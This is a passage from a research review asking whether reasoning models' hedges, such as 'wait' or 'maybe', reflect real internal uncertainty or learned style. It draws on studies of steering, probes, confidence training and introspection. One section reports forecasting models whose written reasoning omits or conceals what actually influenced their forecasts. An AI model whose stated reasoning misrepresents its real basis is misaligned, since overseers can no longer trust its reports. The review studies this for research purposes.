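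Training on another model's traces doesn't always make a model sound more hesitant. The DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B share a base model but received different reasoning training. Qwen3-8B had very high token confidence but much lower decisiveness, and its cMFG\* was 0.55 on HLE and 0.59 on LegalBench. The DeepSeek model was more decisive and had lower token confidence, so its decisiveness and confidence were closer together and its cMFG\* was higher, at 0.79 on both datasets. One explanation is that imitation moves a model's tone towards that of its training traces, whether the model starts out more or less decisive than they are. The imitation is incomplete, because the DeepSeek model was more decisive than its teacher even though the teacher performed better.

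Tone was also hard to change by instruction. The researchers combined the metacognitive prompt that had worked best in ordinary models with a request to express confidence in the trace. On AIME, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 63% to 77%, but its decisiveness barely changed (0.83 to 0.85), and average cMFG\* across models and datasets stayed about the same. As a trace approached its answer, the match between tone and confidence improved in QwQ-32B but became slightly worse in the DeepSeek model.

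### Doubt after the answer has settled

If a model goes on doubting an answer that is already fixed, its doubts may have little to do with choosing the answer. To find when the answer becomes fixed, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each trace after every sentence, told the model to stop reasoning and answer, and recorded the answer and its probability. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises that probability the most.

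In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest rise, so the answer usually emerged in one jump. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 23% of the way through those of a Gemma 4 model. The text after the boundary rarely changed the answer but still contained frequent hedging and rechecking.

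In many traces, gpt-oss-20b showed real indecision before the boundary. If forced to stop then, it would have given one or more other answers, with an average probability of 0.69. Separate traces for the same mathematics problem had similar sets of these intermediate answers, which suggests the answers were not random. The median overlap was 0.71, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Traces with intermediate answers were more than twice as long as those without.

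The same expressions of doubt can therefore appear while the model is still choosing between answers or after it has chosen. The main analysis counts sentence openings such as "wait" only after the boundary, so it doesn't show whether they are more common before it.

Scalena and colleagues call the later part of the trace epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed intact in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

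The comparison is biased toward their conclusion, because the model could still see the intact first part of the trace when the later part was corrupted, but saw no later part when the first part was corrupted. Even so, heavily corrupting the later part changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model does use that text. The researchers also kept only traces where the model had been wrong without reasoning and reasoning had clearly increased its confidence, so the sample excludes easy questions.

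A check can be useful even when it leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still learned something, because a different result would have led them to change the total. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that later reasoning might help calibrate the model's confidence, an effect their test of the final answer can't detect.

They also trained a probe to recognise from a model's activations whether its current answer was final. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of mathematics problems, stopping as soon as the probe detected a final answer shortened the trace by 39% but kept only 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row shortened it by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. The activations thus often show that the model has settled on an answer while its text still sounds doubtful, which fits the separate-signal view.

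### Whether confidence controls backtracking

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a model go back over an answer it has just proposed. The study tested three models with 32 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and science questions. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times. A word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" followed 52% to 62% of the earlier proposals but fewer than 2% of the final ones.

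Most backtracking words, such as "wait", therefore didn't lead to a different answer. Some must have come before a real revision, since 11% to 16% of traces contained more than one answer. The probability of a backtracking word after a proposal tended to be either below 0.1 or above 0.9. Token confidence is therefore often high when a model writes "wait", which makes it a poor measure of the doubt the word expresses.

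To find an internal confidence signal, the researchers followed each proposal with an inserted sentence in which the model rated its confidence from 0 to 9. The ratings correlated only weakly with whether the model then stopped reasoning, at 0.15 overall. The highest possible correlation was about 0.59, because most proposals are not final. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01.

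They then built a steering vector from the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings. Adding it at the end of a proposal lowered the probability of a backtracking word (by 0.22 in Qwen3 32B), and subtracting it raised that probability (by 0.42). A second vector, built from the difference between final and earlier proposals, had almost the same effect on backtracking but much less effect on the ratings. It moved Qwen's rating by 1.2 points between its two extremes, compared with 4.3 points for the first vector.

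Models give higher confidence ratings later in a trace, so the vector could mainly reflect position. To check this, the researchers built a new vector from high-rated and low-rated proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position between the two groups, but the new vector kept 89% of the original effect on backtracking, so the vector does not mainly track position.

This is good evidence that something behind the ratings can also influence expressions of doubt, and it is the closest link so far between the scores a model gives on request and the words it writes unprompted. It is weaker evidence that models normally rely on this signal. Without steering, the correlation between a proposal's position along the confidence vector and stopping was 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen3, but 0.00 in the third model, which had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. In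 that model, position along the vector still correlated with the probability of a backtracking word, so the model isn't simply writing "wait" by rote.

Steering also shows that some of the doubt is useful. When Cheng and colleagues steered the models towards confidence from the start of a trace, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. The drop could partly be chance, since there were only 30 problems, although accuracy fell only to 79.2% when steering began after 5,000 tokens. Continuous steering after an answer had appeared shortened traces with little loss of accuracy. Doubt seems to matter more while a model is still choosing its approach than after it has an answer.

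A written hedge can also cause further doubt. The researchers replaced the last proposal in a trace with a sentence that hedged the same answer. In Qwen3, this reduced the chance that the model would soon stop reasoning by 15.8%, compared with 3.1% for a neutral replacement. The hedge had this effect even though it did not come from the model's own assessment, so an expression of doubt can start as a habit and then change what the model does next.

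### Predicting errors from the amount of hedging

Even if many doubt markers are habitual, their number might reveal which answers are likely to be wrong. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested this on 5,455 multiple-choice questions and answers from seven models. Their hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = h / (v + 1),

where h is the number of hedges in a trace, such as "maybe", and v is the number of phrases that signal checking, such as "let me check". A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, and one with six hedges and five checks scores 1. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model does something about it.

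The ratio separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as a requested confidence score (0.75) and semantic entropy (0.74). Combining the ratio with the requested score raised the AUROC to 0.79. A quarter of the traces had no hedges, and 96.1% of those reached the correct answer. Accuracy over all traces was about 80%, so traces with at least one hedge must have been right roughly 75% of the time.

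Ordinary answers show the reverse pattern. In *Wrong with Confidence*, about 40% of unhedged answers were wrong. Hedging is so common in traces that its absence stands out. The tasks and models also differ, so the two error rates are not directly comparable.

Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 hedge-free traces marked wrong and judged that only eight contained clear mistakes. They attributed the rest to faulty grading or ambiguous questions. This would raise the accuracy to 99.4%, but that figure is too favourable because they didn't look for grading mistakes among the answers marked right. For three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, they had only summaries of the traces. These summaries supplied 838 of the 1,384 hedge-free cases, and summarising may have removed hedges that the original traces contained.

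Such results can also arise without any self-assessment. If a model put a hedge into 5% of its sentences at random, a trace of 20 sentences would have a 36% chance of containing no hedges, while a trace of 200 sentences would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. Hedge-free traces would then nearly always be short, and if the model writes short traces for easy questions, hedge-free traces would usually be correct. The ratio also rises with length, from 0.5 for a trace with one hedge and one check to 0.91 for a trace with ten of each.

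In the four models with full traces, HVR had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for trace length. HVR also did better in these models when Pandey and colleagues combined each measure with the requested score. Across all seven models, though, the advantage could be due to chance. So word choice adds some information beyond trace length, but it may still reflect how hard the question is for any model. Pandey and colleagues note that HVR also depends on a stable style. If a developer trained a model to hedge less, more of its wrong answers could count as hedge-free.

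### How longer reasoning affects the final score

The trace may also help the model judge its answer at the end. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 270 questions and had it give a confidence score with each answer. Whenever the model started to end its reasoning before using a fixed number of tokens, they added "Wait," to make it continue.

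Without reasoning, the model's confidence scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised this to about 0.80. On factual questions, 200 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, close to the 0.89 for semantic entropy. Accuracy barely changed (51% to 53%), but the model got better at recognising which of its answers were wrong. Its average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

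The researchers inserted the word "Wait" themselves, so it could not have expressed the model's doubt. It still led to text that improved the confidence score. This is the best example of a doubt marker prompting useful computation.

Podolak and Verma draw a stronger conclusion, that the model has no usable internal sense of its uncertainty until it writes out alternatives. They gave GPT-4o-mini only the reasoning trace and had it estimate which answers the DeepSeek model might give. The uncertainty in those estimates separated right from wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own score did (0.84 against 0.85), and the two measures correlated at 0.57. So by the end of a long trace, a reader can get most of the information about likely errors from the text.

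However, this doesn't show where the information came from. An internal signal could have made the model mention a rival answer. The prompt also told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence. As a result, some traces contained remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that", which a reader could pick up. The DeepMind experiments on Gemma found a confidence signal after short answers without any reasoning. In Magistral, information about the rating built up along the trace. Reasoning could strengthen or clarify such a signal without being its only source.

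These results are compatible with the drop in faithful calibration after Llama's reasoning training, because that comparison concerned the tone of each step, while Podolak and Verma studied one confidence score at the end. A trace can express far more doubt than the model's confidence warrants and still set out the alternatives the model needs to give a better final score.

### Forecasts that precede their reasoning

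Forecasting may be an exception to the benefit of longer reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read news articles and predict events. The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained for this task with reinforcement learning. The model reasons about a question, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is correct.

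The researchers trained probes on the model's activations over the whole trace to predict whether the forecast would be correct. The probes had a much lower expected calibration error than the stated probabilities, both for this model and for two GLM models that had not been trained for the study. As with other correctness probes, this result shows that the activations contain useful information about errors, but not that the model had assessed its own forecast.

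A second experiment tested whether the trace reflects what influenced the forecast. The researchers removed an article from the prompt and compared the new forecast and trace with the originals. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning didn't change accordingly. The size of the change in the forecast had a correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the trace, but 0.57 with the change in the probe's activations. When the researchers inserted misleading evidence instead, the model concealed its influence in only 2.9% of cases, so the traces reflected the effect of added evidence more reliably than the effect of missing evidence.

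Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger, 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer before it had reasoned. Its answer and confidence were largely the same as those it gave after reasoning, and the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. If the forecast and its probability are mostly fixed at the start, a "maybe" halfway through the trace can't be the source of the final doubt, though it could still reflect doubt present from the beginning.

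The contrast with the DeepSeek model may come from the task. A forecasting model has the articles in its prompt and can weigh them as it reads, while a model answering from memory may benefit from writing down several candidates. The models' training also differed, so we can't tell from these studies which difference matters.

### Why many weak markers can be informative

A doubt marker such as "wait" can carry almost no information at a single step and still be useful when counted over a whole trace. Suppose a model writes a doubt marker in 30% of steps when its final answer will be wrong and in 25% when it will be right. Checking one step for a marker separates the two kinds of trace with an AUROC of only 0.525, barely better than guessing. Counting markers over 100 steps raises the AUROC to about 0.79 if the steps are independent. The gain would be smaller in real traces, because one "wait"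 often leads to another.

For this to work, the markers must tend in the same direction throughout a trace. They seem to do so for errors, as *SELFDOUBT* found, but not for every internal measure. Decisiveness correlated no better with sampling consistency across traces than across steps, perhaps because a model can consistently follow a wrong line of reasoning.

A count of hedges is also meaningful only relative to the same model's usual level. Reasoning training reduced Llama's average decisiveness on SuperGPQA by 0.34 without lowering its token confidence, so a difference in hesitation between two differently trained models would reflect their training more than their answers. When a model hedges more than usual in a trace, its answer may well be wrong, though much of that link may be due to the difficulty of the question.

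The number of doubt expressions in a trace doesn't show which claim is doubtful. If a model writes "wait" after giving 1874 as a bridge's opening date, the word alone is little reason to distrust the date, because models often write it after answers they never change. If the trace then reaches 1876 before returning to 1874, that is better evidence of doubt about the date, because the model has produced a real alternative.

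## What models learn when trained to state their confidence

Reasoning training made Llama sound more doubtful as a side effect of imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. Other researchers have trained models specifically to express confidence, and the resulting scores and hedges are often much better than those that prompting produces. This training might connect the model's words to an uncertainty signal it already has, or it might teach the model to match certain phrases to certain kinds of question, such as "certainly" for famous bridges and "possibly" for obscure ones. Matching phrases to questions in this way could be quite accurate even if the model never used that signal.

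### Rewarding confidence that matches the facts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs containing statements such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from Llama. Another model then merged these into one summary and gave each claim a confidence statement based on how many of the paragraphs it appeared in. Llama learned to imitate these summaries, so at this stage it was trained to match its stated confidence to how often a claim appeared in its own samples.

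Reinforcement learning then changed the target to the facts. A reader model saw the paragraph and a related trivia question, and divided its probability among possible answers. The main part of the reward was

R = log f(y),

where f(y) is the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. If a paragraph about the bridge leads the reader to give the right engineer a probability of 0.6, the reward is −0.51. If it leads the reader to give him only 0.1, the reward is −2.30. On average, the reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

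Readers of these paragraphs made better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from a Llama version trained only for accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The model was trained only on trivia, but its confidence statements were also reasonably well calibrated in biographies of 500 people. Individual statements could still be badly wrong. In a biography of Rory Byrne, a South African racing car designer, the model was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". It was also 90% confident that he had won design awards including the Loeb Award, which is a prize for business journalism.

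Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. For a sentence with stated confidence c and fact-checked correctness f, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the core of the reward is

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

A false sentence with a confidence of 0.9 contributes −2.30, and one with a confidence of 0.2 contributes only −0.22. The training topics came from real conversations with chatbots. The table shows results for Llama on new topics of that kind and on two other sets of long answers. It compares the trained scores with scores from a simple prompt and with an estimate based on agreement among samples:

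| Test set and measure | Prompted scores | Agreement among samples | Trained scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat topics, calibration error | 0.060 | 0.215 | 0.082 |
| Chat topics, rank correlation | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Biographies, calibration error | 0.241 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Biographies, rank correlation | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| PopQA, calibration error | 0.237 | 0.232 | 0.051 |
| PopQA, rank correlation | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

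The rank correlations are more informative. Before training, the scores barely distinguished more accurate sentences from less accurate ones, even though their calibration error on the chat topics was the lowest of the three. After training, they ranked sentences at least as well as agreement among samples did. Combining the two kinds of estimate improved the rank correlation by about another 0.05, so the trained scores not only take less computation but also contain information that agreement among samples lacks.

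Training partly taught the model how to use the confidence scale. After a false sentence about an AI system called MiniGPT-4, the Llama version trained with reinforcement learning gave the highest probabilities to the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, in that order. A version trained only to imitate examples gave the highest probability to 0 and the second highest to 10. The reinforcement learning version had learned that 2 is closer to 3 than to 10, which is a useful convention but not knowledge about the model's own state.

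In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) introduced CURE, a method in which a model reasons about a request before writing a long answer. In this reasoning, the model lists the claims it could make, with a confidence score for each, and it then writes the answer from the claims that score above a threshold. To train the scores, Liu and Wang had a larger model edit the reasoning trace, keeping the claims but changing the scores and the remarks about confidence to match an automatic fact-checker's verdicts. They then trained the original model to prefer the edited trace to its own. A later stage rewarded true claims but left the confidence wording alone.

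Liu and Wang kept the stages apart because a combined reward failed. For each claim, it was

z + 1 − (z − p)² − 0.6,

where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, p is the stated confidence, and the final 0.6 discourages the model from adding doubtful claims. Replacing a false claim with a true one adds a full point through the first term. Good confidence scores add much less. If 84% of claims are true, a model that writes 0.84 every time loses only 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.13 points per claim compared with perfect scores. In the experiment, about 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9.

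When trained in separate stages, Llama 3.1 8B produced confidence scores that separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.667 on FactBench, a set of varied requests. Training with the combined reward reached at most 0.621, and the original model's token probabilities reached 0.541. In biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the trained scores were slightly worse at separating true from false claims (0.676) than the original model's token probabilities (0.691). The same method raised the AUROC in Qwen3 4B's biographies from 0.513 to 0.672.

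CURE shows how a model can learn a way of expressing doubt in its reasoning. When a trained model writes that it can't verify a date, it is using a kind of remark it learned from an editing model that had a fact-checker's verdict. On new topics, the trained model must rely on some cue to decide when to write such remarks, but that cue could be the obscurity of the subject as easily as the model's own uncertainty.

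### Rewarding confidence that matches the model

Other methods train a model to describe its own consistency, without checking whether its answers are correct. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) present one called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They sampled ten short answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how far each answer agreed with the other nine. They then added a hedge to each answer from a fixed table, such as "possible" for a consistency between 0.40 and 0.55 and "very likely" for one between 0.80 and 0.90. Finally, they trained the model to reproduce its own answers with these hedges.

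In OLMo2 13B, cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, and the trained model scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. These scores are barely above the 0.75 that a model would get by attaching the same middling hedge to every answer, but the trained model's hedges varied. On PopQA, it called 34% of its answers "impossible" and only 2% "certain". Training left the mix of answers almost unchanged, so the improvement came from the wording, not from more consistent answers. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

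The hedges can be odd. A typical answer reads "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us". Low consistency means the model often gives other names, which is a reason for doubt but hardly makes the answer "impossible". The choice of words mattered little, since a different set of phrases gave a cMFG of 0.80. The model evidently learned to match whatever phrases it was given to some underlying quantity.

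The hedge comes before the name in these sentences, so it can't come from a signal that forms only after the answer, like the one in Gemma. It may reflect a prediction of how much the model's answers would vary. The hedge may also influence which name follows, because a model trained on such sentences should be more likely to produce a rare name after "It is almost impossible that". Placing the hedge after the answer, where the model could evaluate what it had written, worked less well in all three models tested (0.73 in OLMo2 13B). Eikema and colleagues suggest that hedges within the sentence are more natural and therefore easier to learn.

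*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* adds a second layer of self-assessment. A model writes a confidence score for each sentence, and the main reward depends on how well these scores match its sampling consistency. It also predicts what share of its scores will match. If F is the actual share and P the prediction, the quality of this self-judgement is

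Z = 1 − (P − F)².

The training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. When a response has above-average faithfulness, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If three of the four scores in an answer match, F is 0.75. A prediction of 0.5 then gives a multiplier of 1.94, and a prediction of 0 gives 1.44.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets, which included mathematics problems with long solutions. The average faithful calibration (cMFG\*) was:

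| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3 scored 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on HaluEval, a hallucination test. With metacognitive feedback, it scored 0.85 and 0.82, so what it learned was much less specific to the training questions. But the feedback also strengthens the faithfulness reward, because the multiplier is close to 2 whenever the prediction is roughly right. The improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning could therefore come from better self-judgement or from the stronger reward. Comparing the method with training that uses a fixed multiplier of about 1.9 would separate the two.

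The reward also included accuracy and factual calibration, and Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%. Its answers therefore changed as well as its confidence scores, and faithful calibration can improve if either moves closer to the other. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, added the hedges when it rewrote the answers using the scores. The results are evidence about trained scores for sentences, but they don't show that Llama or Qwen3 learned to place hedges.

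### When a model is consistently wrong

When a model repeats the same false claim across samples, rewarding it for confidence that matches the facts conflicts with rewarding it for confidence that matches its own consistency. Suppose a model names Thomas Reed as a bridge's engineer in all twenty samples, and Reed is the wrong man. The first reward is highest if the model expresses no confidence in the name, and the second is highest if it expresses complete confidence.

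There is also an intermediate target. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, measured how often the samples agreed and converted each level of agreement into the average accuracy of answers at that level. If the model is right about 80% of the claims it repeats in every sample, the targets are:

| Training target | True claim in every sample | False claim in every sample |
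|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Agreement among samples | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average accuracy at that level of agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the model can't tell the two claims apart, a factual reward will also lead it to output 0.80. But this reward favors using any cue that separates them, such as the obscurity of the bridge or a type of question the model usually gets wrong. Rewarding agreement penalizes the use of such cues, because lower confidence in the false claim would no longer match the samples.

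Even models trained on factual labels may learn their own consistency first. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They compared these predictions with the models' actual accuracy and with the concentration of their answers,

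1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy over the M options. The training and test questions covered different topics. For Qwen3.5 9B on new medical topics, the predictions correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On new kinds of arithmetic problem, which were closer to the training problems, the predictions correlated at 0.84 with concentration and 0.99 with accuracy.

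Early in training, the models learned to predict how concentrated their own answers were, and this carried over to other datasets. They learned to predict accuracy later, and mainly on questions close to the training topics. This looks like a mixture of readout and learned mapping, since predicting concentration relies on a property of the model's own answers, while catching consistent errors depends on having seen similar questions. However, a trained probe produced the predictions, and the training left the models unable to answer questions, so a model may not learn the same two things while writing hedges in an essay.

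Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give confidence scores for short answers, and the models seem to have learned a narrow skill. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gains were smaller in medicine, law and other domains absent from training. Training on scores also didn't reliably help the models choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training on such choices didn't reliably improve their scores. If the models had gained general access to one uncertainty signal, training on either task should have improved both. Training may instead have connected that signal to one form of output at a time, or taught a separate mapping for each task.

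### What changes inside the model

Looking inside a model before and after training should help to distinguish a new connection from a new skill. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to reason about factual questions, give a short answer and then state a confidence p. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

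q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²,

which is highest at p = q.

Expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating lower confidence across the board would explain much of the improvement in calibration, since the model had been far too confident. In a related comparison, rescaling the untrained model's confidence scores reduced the error from 0.357 to 0.185. But the model also learned to state higher confidence in answers that were more likely to be correct. If it had always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy, 0.358, its Brier score would have been 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.230. Its actual score was 0.166, where lower is better.

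To find out what training had changed, the researchers compared the trained and untrained models' token probabilities at each position. Almost all of the difference was at the confidence digit, and the reasoning was largely unaffected. They then converted the hidden state at that digit into token probabilities layer by layer. Before training, the late layers favoured high scores for right and wrong answers alike, but after training they favoured low scores for many wrong answers. The overall geometry of the hidden states at this position hardly changed in any layer.

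Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had. Their results make it unlikely that the model built a large new mechanism for judging answers. But the model wouldn't need one to learn a mapping from features such as the topic or the familiarity of a name to a score. A small change in the late layers could produce this mapping without altering the geometry much. To show that the score depends on an earlier self-assessment, researchers would need to change that assessment and see whether the score changes too, as in the swap experiments on Gemma. Guo and colleagues did intervene on a single token's state, but they treat the results as only suggestive.

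They also trained a model to insert a special uncertainty marker during its reasoning. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If an answer has probability q of being correct, it earns an average of 7q − 2 points without the marker and 3.5q with it, so inserting the marker earns more when q is below about 57%. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%.

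Here the late layers did change considerably. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the model had to build a new state for signalling doubt in the middle of its reasoning, not just refine an existing one. That would favour a learned skill over a simple readout, at least in reasoning traces. But the model may also have needed new representations merely to write a marker that had no earlier role in its text. A probe on the states around the marker could predict wrong answers, so the marker was not purely stylistic, but this does not show whether the information existed before training.

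### A failed distillation and its rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested whether good examples are enough to teach Gemma 3 4B to express a confidence signal it may already have, using a plan registered before the evaluation. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of correct answers to a question determined its confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Under the plan, training used only the questions for which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers.

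The training failed. On new questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 examples had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by writing 95% every time.

With all 2,000 questions included, the AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. This second experiment was not part of the registered plan. The model learned only two levels of confidence. It stated 95% confidence in about half of its answers, of which 77.1% were correct, and 5% in nearly all the others, of which 22.3% were correct. When the researcher shuffled the targets among the questions, the AUROC stayed at 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement.

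Despite the paper's title, the targets depend partly on whether the answers are correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question all ten times, the target is 5%, even though the samples agree completely. The same issue affects the paper's comparison in which the ten-sample signal reaches an AUROC of 0.999. That signal counts correct answers, which requires an answer key, so the result doesn't show how well agreement alone would work.

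The failure is evidence against the idea that practice at stating confidence is enough to make a model express a signal it already has. A probe in a middle layer reached 0.837 before confidence training, so the activations contained substantial information about errors, but the filtered examples did not train the model to use it. The rescue fits both explanations. Gemma may have learned to express its internal uncertainty, or it may have learned which kinds of trivia question tend to have a target of 5%. Shuffling the targets across all questions breaks their link to both the model's uncertainty and the type of question. Shuffling them only among questions of similar topic and difficulty would preserve the link to question type while removing most of the link to the model's uncertainty.

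### Whether another model could learn the same thing

If training gives a model access to its own state, the model should learn to predict its own errors better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on multiple-choice questions. When they saw only the question, the two models predicted Llama's success about equally well, and the same was true for Qwen's. When they also saw the answer, which was typically a paragraph long, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

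Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B on the combined records of eight models. It predicted Llama 3.1 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained on Llama's record alone. Much of the skill at predicting errors was therefore common to all the models. Confidence was measured as the probability of "yes" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct, not as a score or hedge in the text. Still, the same kind of learning could explain much of the success of confidence training.

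These results don't show that the models ignored their own uncertainty. Llama could predict that Qwen will fail on a question about an obscure bridge because Llama itself is unsure of the answer. Predictions based on Llama's uncertainty would be almost as accurate for Qwen as for Llama because similar questions are difficult for both models.

Some evidence suggests that each model also has its own pattern of errors. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence from a record of a model's past attempts. Its estimates still separated successes from failures among questions that the same share of other models had solved, and a model's own record carried information that another model's record did not. But such a record is external information about the model, and a model could learn its own error pattern from feedback without using any internal signal of uncertainty.

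*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training confidence directly as the leading approach. It proposes rewarding a model's confidence score according to how well it ranks an answer against others, including answers to different questions. This suits a user who wants to keep only the most reliable answers. But a model could earn much of the reward by recognising easy questions, so good results would not necessarily show that it has access to its own internal state.

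A useful control would train a model on another model's uncertainty labels. One copy of Llama could learn hedges that match its own sampling consistency, and a second copy could learn hedges that match Qwen's. The test would use new questions on which the two models' consistency differs, with Llama's consistency measured before training so that changes in its answers couldn't create a match. If both copies learned their targets equally well, a mapping from questions to phrases would be enough to explain the result, because Llama has no access to Qwen's state. If the first copy did clearly better, especially on topics absent from training, that would be evidence that it had learned to use information about itself.

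## Tests that could tell self-monitoring from learned style

The experiment with two copies of Llama would show what a model can learn from training, but not whether models already use information about themselves when they hedge. That depends partly on what counts as self-monitoring. Researchers who study introspection in language models disagree about the definition, but their experiments supply most of what a proper test of hedges would need.

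### How strict the definition should be

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use an undemanding definition of introspection, under which a self-report qualifies if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They prompted Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini can't do, and they attributed the description to imitation of human writers.

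They do accept an example involving temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At a low setting, Gemini judged from its own consistent replies that its temperature was low. The setting led to the judgement by shaping the replies, so there was a causal link, though it ran through text that anyone could read.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare a model that infers its own state from its output to a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer. For introspection, they require a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They had four GPT and Gemini models write "factual" or "crazy" sentences at various sampling temperatures, then report the temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence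 and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either.

A hedge can meet one of the two definitions and fail the other. Suppose a model writes "Thomas Reed", then adds "I think" because the name, now in its context, looks like a guess. This hedge meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but it fails the stricter one if another model would also judge the name a guess just by reading it. A hedge that reliably matched how consistently the model gives the same answer across repeated samples might meet both, since an outsider would normally have to generate many more answers to measure that consistency.

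Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two necessary conditions for introspection. Privileged access means that the model's report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". They don't think privileged access is enough, because everything a model does is a computation over hidden states, including tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as classifying a film review as positive.

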